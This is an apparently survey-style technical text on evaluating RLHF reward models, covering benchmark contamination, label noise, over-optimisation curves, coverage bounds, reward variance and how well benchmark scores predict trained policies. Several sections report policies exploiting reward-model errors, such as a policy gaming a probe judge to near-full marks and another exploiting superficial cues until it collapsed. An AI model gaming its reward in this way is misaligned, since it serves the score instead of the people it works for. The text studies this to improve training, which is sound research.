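| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 |
| Skywork and Tülu | 85.9 | 68.0 |

The two models' ranking reverses even though the team tuned neither to the first version of the benchmark. Among outside models, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench came from the same base model or had very similar training data. The effects of data and tuning are hard to separate, because if developers select a dataset partly by its benchmark results, every model trained on it is indirectly tuned to the benchmark.

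### Contaminated training data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs that put their model at the top of RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers then told them that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test. Those prompts came from a set that Llama 3.1 405B had written, and the maintainers suspected that Llama had been trained on the test prompts and reproduced them.

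The team removed the affected pairs from that set, which left about 77,000, and retrained both of its reward models. The scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger, whereas they should have fallen if contamination had been inflating them. A version with every matching prompt removed gave almost the same results.

The team suspects that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's, but it did not test this. Chance could also explain the result, since a score near 93% on about 3,000 pairs has a standard error of roughly half a point, and the team reports only one run for each model. The leak was also limited to prompts. The training data had its own responses and labels, so the models hadn't seen which RewardBench response was right. The experiment is fairly good evidence that this leak did not inflate the score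 much, but it doesn't show what a leak of complete pairs would do.

Preference 700K, a larger mixture that many developers used, also overlapped with RewardBench. It matched 800 of the benchmark's prompts, compared with 673 for Skywork's original data and 460 after the main cleaning. The Skywork team later raised its RewardBench score to 96.8 through further filtering and additions, but held that model back for more tests. The team could not tell whether the gain came from overfitting or would help policy training.

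When a developer keeps its training data private, outsiders have to look for contamination indirectly. HelpSteer2's lead author, Zhilin Wang, tested for it using the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, which include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times at the end. This instruction has nothing to do with which answer is right. Removing it, along with the repeated letters, lowered the accuracy of four Skywork models by 4.6 to 5.9 points. The version trained on the most data fell by 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%. It had originally answered nine more questions correctly than the version trained on less data, but after the removal it answered five fewer.

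The larger fall suggests that this model had learned something about the test's format. Zhilin Wang calls contamination possible but not proven. The set has only 154 questions, and ordinary training data with similar instructions could have had the same effect. Every model also lost accuracy, so the edit was not neutral.

### How label noise shrinks a true gain

Wrong labels on a test make a real gain look smaller. Suppose a reward model has true accuracy $a$, and a share $e$ of the test labels is flipped at random. The model then matches the label in two cases: when it is right and the label is right, and when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

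$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

For an old model with accuracy $a_0$ and a new one with $a_1$, the $e$ at the front cancels in the difference:

$$m_1 - m_0 = (1-2e)(a_1 - a_0)$$

A true gain of $g$ points therefore reads as $g(1-2e)$:

| Share of labels flipped ($e$) | Measured gain when the true gain is 5 points | Measured accuracy of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 95% |
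| 0.10 | 4.0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 75% |
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 60% |

A larger test measures the shrunken gain more precisely but doesn't undo the shrinkage. It also has to be larger to detect the gain at all. At $e = 0.25$ the gain is half as large, so a test needs about four times as many pairs to distinguish it from zero.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of $e$. If two annotators err independently, each with probability $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives an $e$ of about 0.16. At that error rate, a true gain of 5 points would be measured as about 3.4. This estimate treats every disagreement as an error, although some are differences of taste.

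Only pairs on which two models disagree can make their scores differ, so $e$ should be the share of flipped labels among those pairs. These pairs are probably harder to judge than the rest, which would make their labels less reliable and the shrinkage worse than an estimate based on the overall error rate. The formula also fails if the label errors follow a pattern that a model can share, such as a bias towards longer responses.

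### Three readings of a failed transfer

If a new reward model gains 5 points in-house but only 1 point on a public benchmark, the improvement may be limited to the in-house data. Alternatively, it may be broader than the benchmark shows, because the benchmark's labels are noisy or the old model already scored near the maximum. Or the benchmark may measure something other than what improved.

Relabelling can help to separate these readings, and it needs only the pairs on which the two models disagree. Say there are 120 such pairs in a benchmark of 1,000. By the published labels, the new model is right on 65 of them and the old model on 55, a difference of 10 pairs or 1 point. Careful annotators who don't know which model chose which response label the 120 pairs again under the benchmark's rules. A second group labels them under the developer's rules. The counts show how often the new model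 and the old model are right:

| Under the benchmark's rules (new : old) | Under the developer's rules (new : old) | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 85 : 35 | 85 : 35 | The gain is real, and noisy labels hid it |
| 65 : 55 | 85 : 35 | The benchmark measures something else |
| 65 : 55 | 65 : 55 | The gain was local to the in-house prompts and responses |

In the first case, the new model leads by 50 pairs, the full 5 points, and the published labels must have been wrong on about 40% of the disputed pairs. If the two models were equally good, their counts would typically differ by about 11 pairs through chance, so 85 to 35 is a clear result, but 65 to 55 could easily be chance. In the last case, fresh in-house pairs would show whether there was any local improvement.

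When a model scores near the maximum on a benchmark, its developer needs a harder test with similar labels to measure further improvement. A model at 95% can gain at most 5 points, and less if some of its remaining errors come from wrong labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page lists the first version as saturated, so a developer whose model gains nothing there could try RewardBench 2 or the hard tier of RM-Bench. If the model improves on the harder test, the first version was too easy to show the gain.

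A reward model that scores well on a general benchmark can do poorly on a narrower one. Skywork's second-generation Llama model averages 84.1 on RewardBench 2. On IF-RewardBench, which tests how well a model ranks responses by their compliance with instructions, Chen and colleagues report a rank correlation of only 0.133 between its ranking and the correct one. A perfect ranking would score 1, and Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.513. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, and no model exceeds 76% in any of its three domains. The older InternLM2-7B beats the same Skywork model in two of them, by 71.7% to 67.0% and by 75.0% to 71.9%. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) similarly finds that social bias does not reliably fall as scores on standard benchmarks rise.

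## What policy training does to a reward model's errors

A benchmark tests a reward model on responses collected in advance. In policy training, the reward model's scores help determine which responses it judges next, so some of its errors matter far more than their frequency on a benchmark would suggest.

### How training finds the errors

At the start of RLHF, most of the policy's responses resemble those in the preference data, and the reward model scores them reasonably well, but a few get scores that are too high. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether the score comes from quality or from an error, so the next batch contains more of the overrated responses and more variations on them. Underrated responses become rarer, so the policy may lose some good ones, but these errors don't multiply. Over thousands of steps, the policy concentrates on responses that the reward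 model overrates.

The KL penalty limits the effect without removing it. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective exactly is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the response ends up about 148 ($e^5$) times as likely as it should be relative to correctly scored responses.

The errors also tend to grow as policy training proceeds. The responses in the preference data came from earlier models, which rarely wrote the kind of response the policy is moving towards, so few comparisons constrain the reward model's scores for such responses.

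Best-of-N sampling has the same selection effect without any training. Suppose that the true quality of a language model's responses follows a standard normal distribution and that the reward model scores 99% of them perfectly. The other 1% have a true quality of −1 but get a score of 5, higher than practically any other response. The chance that at least one of N responses is overrated, and that an overrated response is therefore selected, is $1 - 0.99^N$.

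| N | Chance that an overrated response wins | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.25 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.60 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.83 | −0.71 |

True quality rises with the score up to about N = 16. After that, the score keeps rising while quality falls, and at N = 256 the highest-scoring response is on average worse than one picked at random. Yet this reward model has a pairwise accuracy of about 98% on the language model's responses, because only 2% of pairs contain an overrated response.

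### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or with PPO, and tracked its score from the gold model.

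With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold scores followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ is the early rate of improvement and $b$ is the strength of over-optimisation. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak gold score of $a^2/4b$ at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-N. If a better reward model has the same $a$ and half the $b$, this peak is twice as high and occurs at four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$.

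The team chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then found that it still fitted well with up to 60,000. The formula's constants improved smoothly as proxy size increased, and more training data generally helped. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

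Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gold score, so comparing the KL divergence of two differently trained policies doesn't show which is more over-optimised. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given KL divergence. It kept the policy from moving further, much as stopping training early would have, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

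They also work out what would happen if the proxy score were the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. A share $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of any increase in the proxy score would then be real, the same share as when choosing the best-scoring version on an in-house test. The proxy score would exaggerate every gain, but the gold score would never fall. The fall the team observed requires errors that dominate among the highest scores, like the overrated response in the example.

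The gold reward model labelled every pair without noise and had the same architecture as the proxies. Human annotators disagree with one another, and no single score captures their preferences, so the shape of the curves may carry over to human judgements better than their constants do.

Later research extended the result to direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these algorithms' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

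### The coverage coefficient

A gold model makes the gap between score and quality visible in an experiment. A theoretical bound can say what the gap depends on when no gold model exists. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compare the objective a developer measures, using a learned reward model and a finite sample, with the objective under the true reward. They split the difference into three parts:

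- Sampling error comes from measuring the policy on a limited number of prompts and responses.
- Reward shift error comes from the reward model's mistakes on the responses that the policy now writes.
- KL clipping error arises because developers often cap extreme log-probability ratios at a threshold $\tau$ to keep training stable.

For a fixed policy, rewards between 0 and 1, $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the sampling error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

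$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)(1+2\beta\tau)\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 prompts, four responses each, $\beta = 0.1$, $\tau = 5$ and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.14. Unlimited responses to the same prompts would reduce it only to 0.09, so adding prompts helps more than adding responses. A lower $\tau$ also reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error, which more data won't remove.

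The reward shift error is the part that concerns generalisation:

$$\text{reward shift error} \;\le\; C(\theta)\,\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}, \qquad C(\theta) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on $D_{\text{train}}$, the distribution of prompts and responses it was trained on. $D_\theta$ is the distribution of prompts and responses when the trained policy generates the responses. The coverage coefficient $C(\theta)$ is 1 when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the policy often generates responses that are rare in $D_{\text{train}}$.

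For example, suppose the overrated response has a true reward of 0 and a score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that it makes up 1% of the training distribution and that all other scores are correct. The mean squared error is then 0.01, and its square root is 0.1. If a policy writes this response 92.4% of the time, as often as best-of-256 sampling selected it, the response is 92.4 times as common as in the training distribution. The coverage coefficient is about $\sqrt{0.01 \times 92.4^2} = 9.24$, so the bound is $9.24 \times 0.1 = 0.924$. The actual error is also 0.924, the largest the bound allows.

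This need not happen. Another reward model might be wrong by 0.1 on every response, which gives it the same $L_{\text{train}}$ and the same bound, but no policy could raise its error above 0.1. A developer can't tell from the bound which of the two reward models is in use.

Tang and colleagues also show that the coefficient is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. Separating the two may help diagnose a disappointing policy, since new prompts and new response styles call for different data. But both $L_{\text{train}}$ and the coefficient are hard to measure. $L_{\text{train}}$ is defined against the true reward, which preference labels don't reveal, and high pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee that it is small. The response factor depends on the worst prompt. If the policy writes anything that had zero probability in the training distribution,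 the coefficient is infinite or undefined and the bound is uninformative. A lower $L_{\text{train}}$ also doesn't guarantee a smaller bound, because training against the new reward model may move the policy further from the data.

### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. Razin and colleagues, whose theoretical example of a perfectly accurate but slow teacher came up earlier, trace the problem to reward variance. This is the variance of the scores over the responses that a policy writes to one prompt:

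$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

If all the likely responses score almost the same, a small change in the policy hardly changes the average reward, so the objective is nearly flat. Higher-order derivatives provably vanish as well, so the slope can't steepen quickly. The minimum time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance at the start of training. Reducing that variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long.

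The same reward model's scores can have high variance for one policy's responses and low variance for another's. For example, a reward model might give a high score to a single excellent response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the excellent response will learn it quickly, but one that almost never writes it will nearly always get the same low score and learn next to nothing.

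To test the theory, the team trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Five learned reward models differed in how much of their preference data came from the policy itself (on-policy) rather than from UltraFeedback's own responses. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed its scores.

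| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the model with compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), a learned reward model even worked better than the true reward. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned model and could start to fall. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but not on the policy's trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

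High variance is not useful unless the reward model is also accurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly. The best of the four for raising the true reward depended on the starting policy.

### A saturated judge

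*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be a practical case of low variance. The judges score answers to science questions against a list of weighted criteria. Generative judges write a verdict on each criterion. Probe judges apply a small linear classifier to a frozen language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The researchers used several judges in turn to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, with four responses per prompt, and had GPT-4o score the results on 100 held-out prompts.

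| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Trained policy's score from GPT-4o | Judge's mean reward late in training | Standard deviation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.911 | 0.032 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 1.000 | 0.0005 |
| 8B generative | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.706 | 0.102 |

Training with each of the three judges improved the policy, which scored 0.232 before training. Macro-F1 averages a judge's performance on criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it misses. The 8B probe had the highest macro-F1 on fixed answers but trained the weakest policy of the three. In every group of four responses that the team inspected, the probe gave all four a reward above 0.95.

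Xie and colleagues suggest that these nearly constant rewards left GRPO with little to learn from. But they measured the rewards at step 800, in eight groups per judge, after the policy had already been optimised against the probe. The saturation could therefore be a result of over-optimisation rather than the cause of weak training. The 8B probe gave its policy almost full marks, while GPT-4o gave that policy about half marks on the reserved prompts. GPT-4o gave zero to one of the policy's answers, which contained repeated fragments of chat formatting. Reward statistics from the first steps of training would help distinguish the two explanations.

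Because GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, a spread of 0.0005 can still produce full-sized updates based on meaningless differences. This would also yield a weak policy, but because of noise rather than the flat objective in Razin and colleagues' theorem.

The comparison also uses only one training run per judge. The 95% intervals for the two probes' policies, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575, reflect only variation in the choice of test prompts. The team fitted the reward probe separately, on 500 labelled responses, whereas the probes in the accuracy test were fitted on 2,400, so the accuracy figures may not exactly describe the judges that trained the policies.

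### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, which makes another kind of hidden error visible. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply uses bullet points. *R-Align* calls this spurious correctness and measures it as the share of correct verdicts whose stated reasons miss the decisive difference between the responses.

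Its main comparison involves two reward models with nearly the same accuracy:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 (in pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Spurious correctness on PPE Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

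The team used each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy earned +1 if the reward model preferred its response to a fixed reference response and −1 otherwise, with a limit on length. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

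Lai and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to exploit the superficial cues behind RRM-32B's verdicts. Comparing two reward models can't establish that, because they also differ in size and training. Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. For RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, it wrote them after being shown the label, so they plausibly justify the label but don't record why anyone chose it. Gemini 3 Pro's own spurious correctness was the lowest of all the models tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, as one would expect when a model judges its reasoning against reasons it wrote itself. People checked 53 of its judgements, all on one reward model's output, and largely agreed (an F1 score of 0.90).

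A later experiment in the same study comes closer to testing the cause. The team trained reward models of two sizes in two ways on the same data. One version earned its training reward for a correct verdict, while the other, R-Align, earned it only if a second language model also accepted its reasons. The team then used each reward model to train a policy that had averaged 53.9 on eight tests before this training.

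| Reward model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdict and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

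The cleanest test compares the two trained 8B models, whose accuracies are within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks. The policies trained with them end up 2.1 points apart. This supports the claim that reasons matter, although the R-Align version also had extra information from a stronger model's judgements of its reasoning. The 14B models provide a counterexample. Training on verdicts alone raised spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, from 40.0% to 46.9% on one of them, yet the resulting policy was slightly better than the one trained with the original Qwen3-14B.

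Lai and colleagues also report correlations with policy performance across their reward models. Accuracy does poorly, while a "fidelity score", the share of pairs with both the right verdict and acceptable reasons, does very well. Much of this contrast depends on RRM-32B. Leaving it out and recalculating from the published scores of the other six models gives a different picture:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, as reported | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, as reported | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
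|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts the policy better than accuracy does, but accuracy is no longer a weak predictor. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only six models in one family. The evidence justifies reading a generative reward model's reasons before training on its verdicts, but it is too weak to forecast the policy from a spurious-correctness rate.

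### Updating the reward model during training

When the policy moves outside the region where the reward model has data, one remedy is to collect new data from the policy's current outputs. This brings the reward model's training distribution closer to the policy's and lowers the coverage coefficient in the bound. New human labels throughout training are expensive, so *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAVE, a method that does without them.

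SAVE adds a second output to the reward model, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. At each training step, the policy writes a group of responses. SAVE treats those that score clearly above the predicted average as good and those clearly below it as bad. It leaves out responses close to the average at first and gradually admits them later. SAVE then updates the reward model, which pushes the bad responses further below the average. The update also raises the good ones above the average as a group, while drawing their scores closer together. The updated model scores the same group again, and these scores train the policy.

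The team started from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and measured its average over six benchmarks, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy supplying the responses:

| Reward model | Average |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.0 |
| More training on existing preference pairs | 76.4 |
| SAVE with a policy that doesn't change | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 77.3 |

When a weaker policy wrote the responses, the gain shrank from 1.3 points to 0.7 and the score on PPE Preference fell by 0.9. Replacing the learned prediction with the group's actual mean score lowered the average to 68.6, so the method is sensitive to how it sets the threshold between good and bad responses.

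A fresh policy trained on the improved reward model won 54.2% of length-controlled comparisons on Alpaca Eval 2, against 51.7% with the original reward model. On Arena Hard, it scored 33.9%, against 30.2% with the original. The policy had scored 31.9% on Arena Hard before any reinforcement learning, so ordinary GRPO with the original reward model lowered its score by 1.7 points, while training with the improved one raised it by 2.0. An LLM judged both tests, and the team has not yet checked the results with human judges or larger models.

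SAVE labels responses using the reward model's own scores, which limits the errors it can correct. The labels may sharpen distinctions that the model already draws roughly right. But the overrated response in the best-of-N example, which scores 5 when the average is near 0, would be labelled good. The update might lower its score towards those of the other responses labelled good, but the target would still be above average, even though the response's true quality is below average. Correcting such an error requires information from outside the reward model.

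Razin and colleagues labelled their on-policy pairs with the simulated true reward, so their experiment gives an idea of what outside labels can add. Replacing half of the UltraFeedback pairs with on-policy ones raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 5.3 points and lowered it on UltraFeedback's responses by only 0.4. Replacing the other half as well added 2 more points on the policy's responses but lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback's by almost 13. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback pairs would have seen even the half-and-half mixture as a slight loss.

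## How well reward-model scores predict the trained policy

The most reliable way to compare two reward models is to train a policy with each and test the policies. This takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare benchmark scores instead, assuming that a reward model with a higher score will train a better policy.

Five studies tested that assumption by applying several reward models to the same policy and comparing the results with the models' scores. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used artificial reward models and a known true reward. Frick and colleagues used real reward models to check their benchmark, PPE, and Malik and colleagues did the same for RewardBench 2. *Personalized RewardBench* and *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) each propose a specialised benchmark, in PRMB's case for counselling dialogues, and claim that it predicts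 results better than existing ones.

| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Outcome measure | Correlation between score and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N; PPO without a KL penalty | Score from a gold reward model | 0.75 for best-of-N, 0.64 for PPO |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 blind votes on Chatbot Arena | 0.77 for accuracy on PPE Preference, negative for RewardBench |
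| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven public tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine public tests | Outcome levels off above a low score |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Best-of-16; PPO without a KL penalty | LLM judge with each user's criteria | 0.26 for best-of-16, 0.37 for PPO (ranks) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Apparently 9 | Best-of-16 | Similarity to a counsellor's reply | 0.70 (ranks) |

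### Reward models with known errors

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The team then compared a policy optimised against the proxy with one optimised against the gold model:

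$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{J^*(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J^*$ is a policy's average score from the gold model and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If the starting policy scores 0, the gold-trained policy 2.0 and the proxy-trained policy 1.5, training on the proxy achieves 75% of the gain from training on the gold model.

A proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's response pairs correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, which understates these correlations, but proxies of similar accuracy did produce quite different policies. The team also ranked the policies and recorded the rank of the one from the most accurate proxy. The reciprocal of that rank averaged 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.50 for a policy that always ranked second.

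How well reward-model accuracy predicts policy performance depends on the test pairs and prompts used to measure it. The most informative pairs compare a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and an excellent response with a middling one for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, compared with only 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts. With PPO, the correlation was only 0.15 even for mathematics prompts.

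Labelling five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the team held the number of human comparisons constant, the extra responses gave PPO no significant advantage.

Testing on the policy's own responses did not consistently help either. This seems to conflict with the finding by Razin and colleagues that reward models trained the policy poorly when they were inaccurate on its responses. The results probably differ because the two teams made their reward models differently. Random label flips damage a model's judgement of every kind of response, so the damage shows up on almost any set of responses. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training responses, which produced models that were accurate on one source and not on another. The accuracy of real reward models also varies by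 source, so it is still worth testing them on the policy's own responses.

Wen and colleagues also work out what accuracy would imply under the independent, normally distributed noise that Gao and colleagues considered, where a fixed share $d$ of any rise in the score is real. The team solves the relation between $d$ and accuracy $a$ numerically, but it has a simple form:

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}, \qquad d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

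If a proxy's errors are independent noise, about 10% of a rise in its score is real when its accuracy is 60%, half when it is 75%, and about 90% when it is 90%. In the experiments, however, proxies with similar accuracy behaved differently. Under one gold model, the true score hardly fell as optimisation went on, while under another it fell for nearly every proxy. Independent noise cannot produce such a fall, so the proxies must have had errors that accuracy did not capture.

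### Human votes on nine policies

Frick and colleagues used human judgements instead of the gold model. They chose nine reward models that were popular and scored well on RewardBench in 2024, and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the chosen response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

The starting policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each of the nine reward models ranked the responses to each prompt, and its top-ranked response became the chosen one. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank, the same for all nine reward models, so the resulting policies differed only because the reward models ranked the responses differently. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies without knowing which was which.

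| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE Correctness | Trained policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 1172 |

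The 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four policies scored below the starting one, but by no more than 6 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points. Training with those four reward models therefore had no measurable benefit, although all four had good RewardBench scores. A large reward model didn't guarantee a good policy either, since the policy trained with the 340-billion-parameter model came last.

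Across the nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Accuracy on PPE Preference predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. This rose to 0.80 when the team judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories, which fits the idea that a policy exploits its reward model's weak spots. Measures of how well a reward model ranks whole chatbots, instead of single responses, had almost no correlation with the Arena scores.

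These figures make PPE look more predictive than it is. PPE Preference, most of the training prompts and the final votes all come from Chatbot Arena, so part of the correlation may reflect the tastes of one site's visitors. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and prompt category. With nine models, the best of 20 independent metrics unrelated to the outcome would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6 by chance. PPE's metrics overlap, so chance probably contributed less here. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop Athene, whose two reward models trained the best policies, though the blind voting protects against direct bias.

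With only nine reward models, a single one can strongly affect the correlation. The correlation between PPE Correctness and the Arena score, calculated from the table, is 0.60 with all nine models and 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

### RewardBench 2 under best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models, starting with the method that needs less computation. A Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven public tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality was the best predictor overall, and mathematics predicted results on mathematics and coding tests especially well.

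The wide range of reward models helps to explain the high figure. If the relation is linear and has the same scatter everywhere, narrowing the spread of benchmark scores to a fraction $u$ changes a correlation $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

The correlation of 0.87 would fall to 0.51 among reward models whose scores spread a third as widely. A developer choosing between a few strong candidates is comparing models within that narrower range, as were Frick and colleagues when they selected their nine models from the top of RewardBench.

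The team then trained the same Tülu model by PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine public tests, and a version trained by DPO on the preference data used for some of the reward models averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores trained worse policies, so the benchmark was a rough guide to which ones to avoid. But above a score of 49.8, higher scores brought little improvement. Policies trained with well-matched reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all averaged close to the DPO result.

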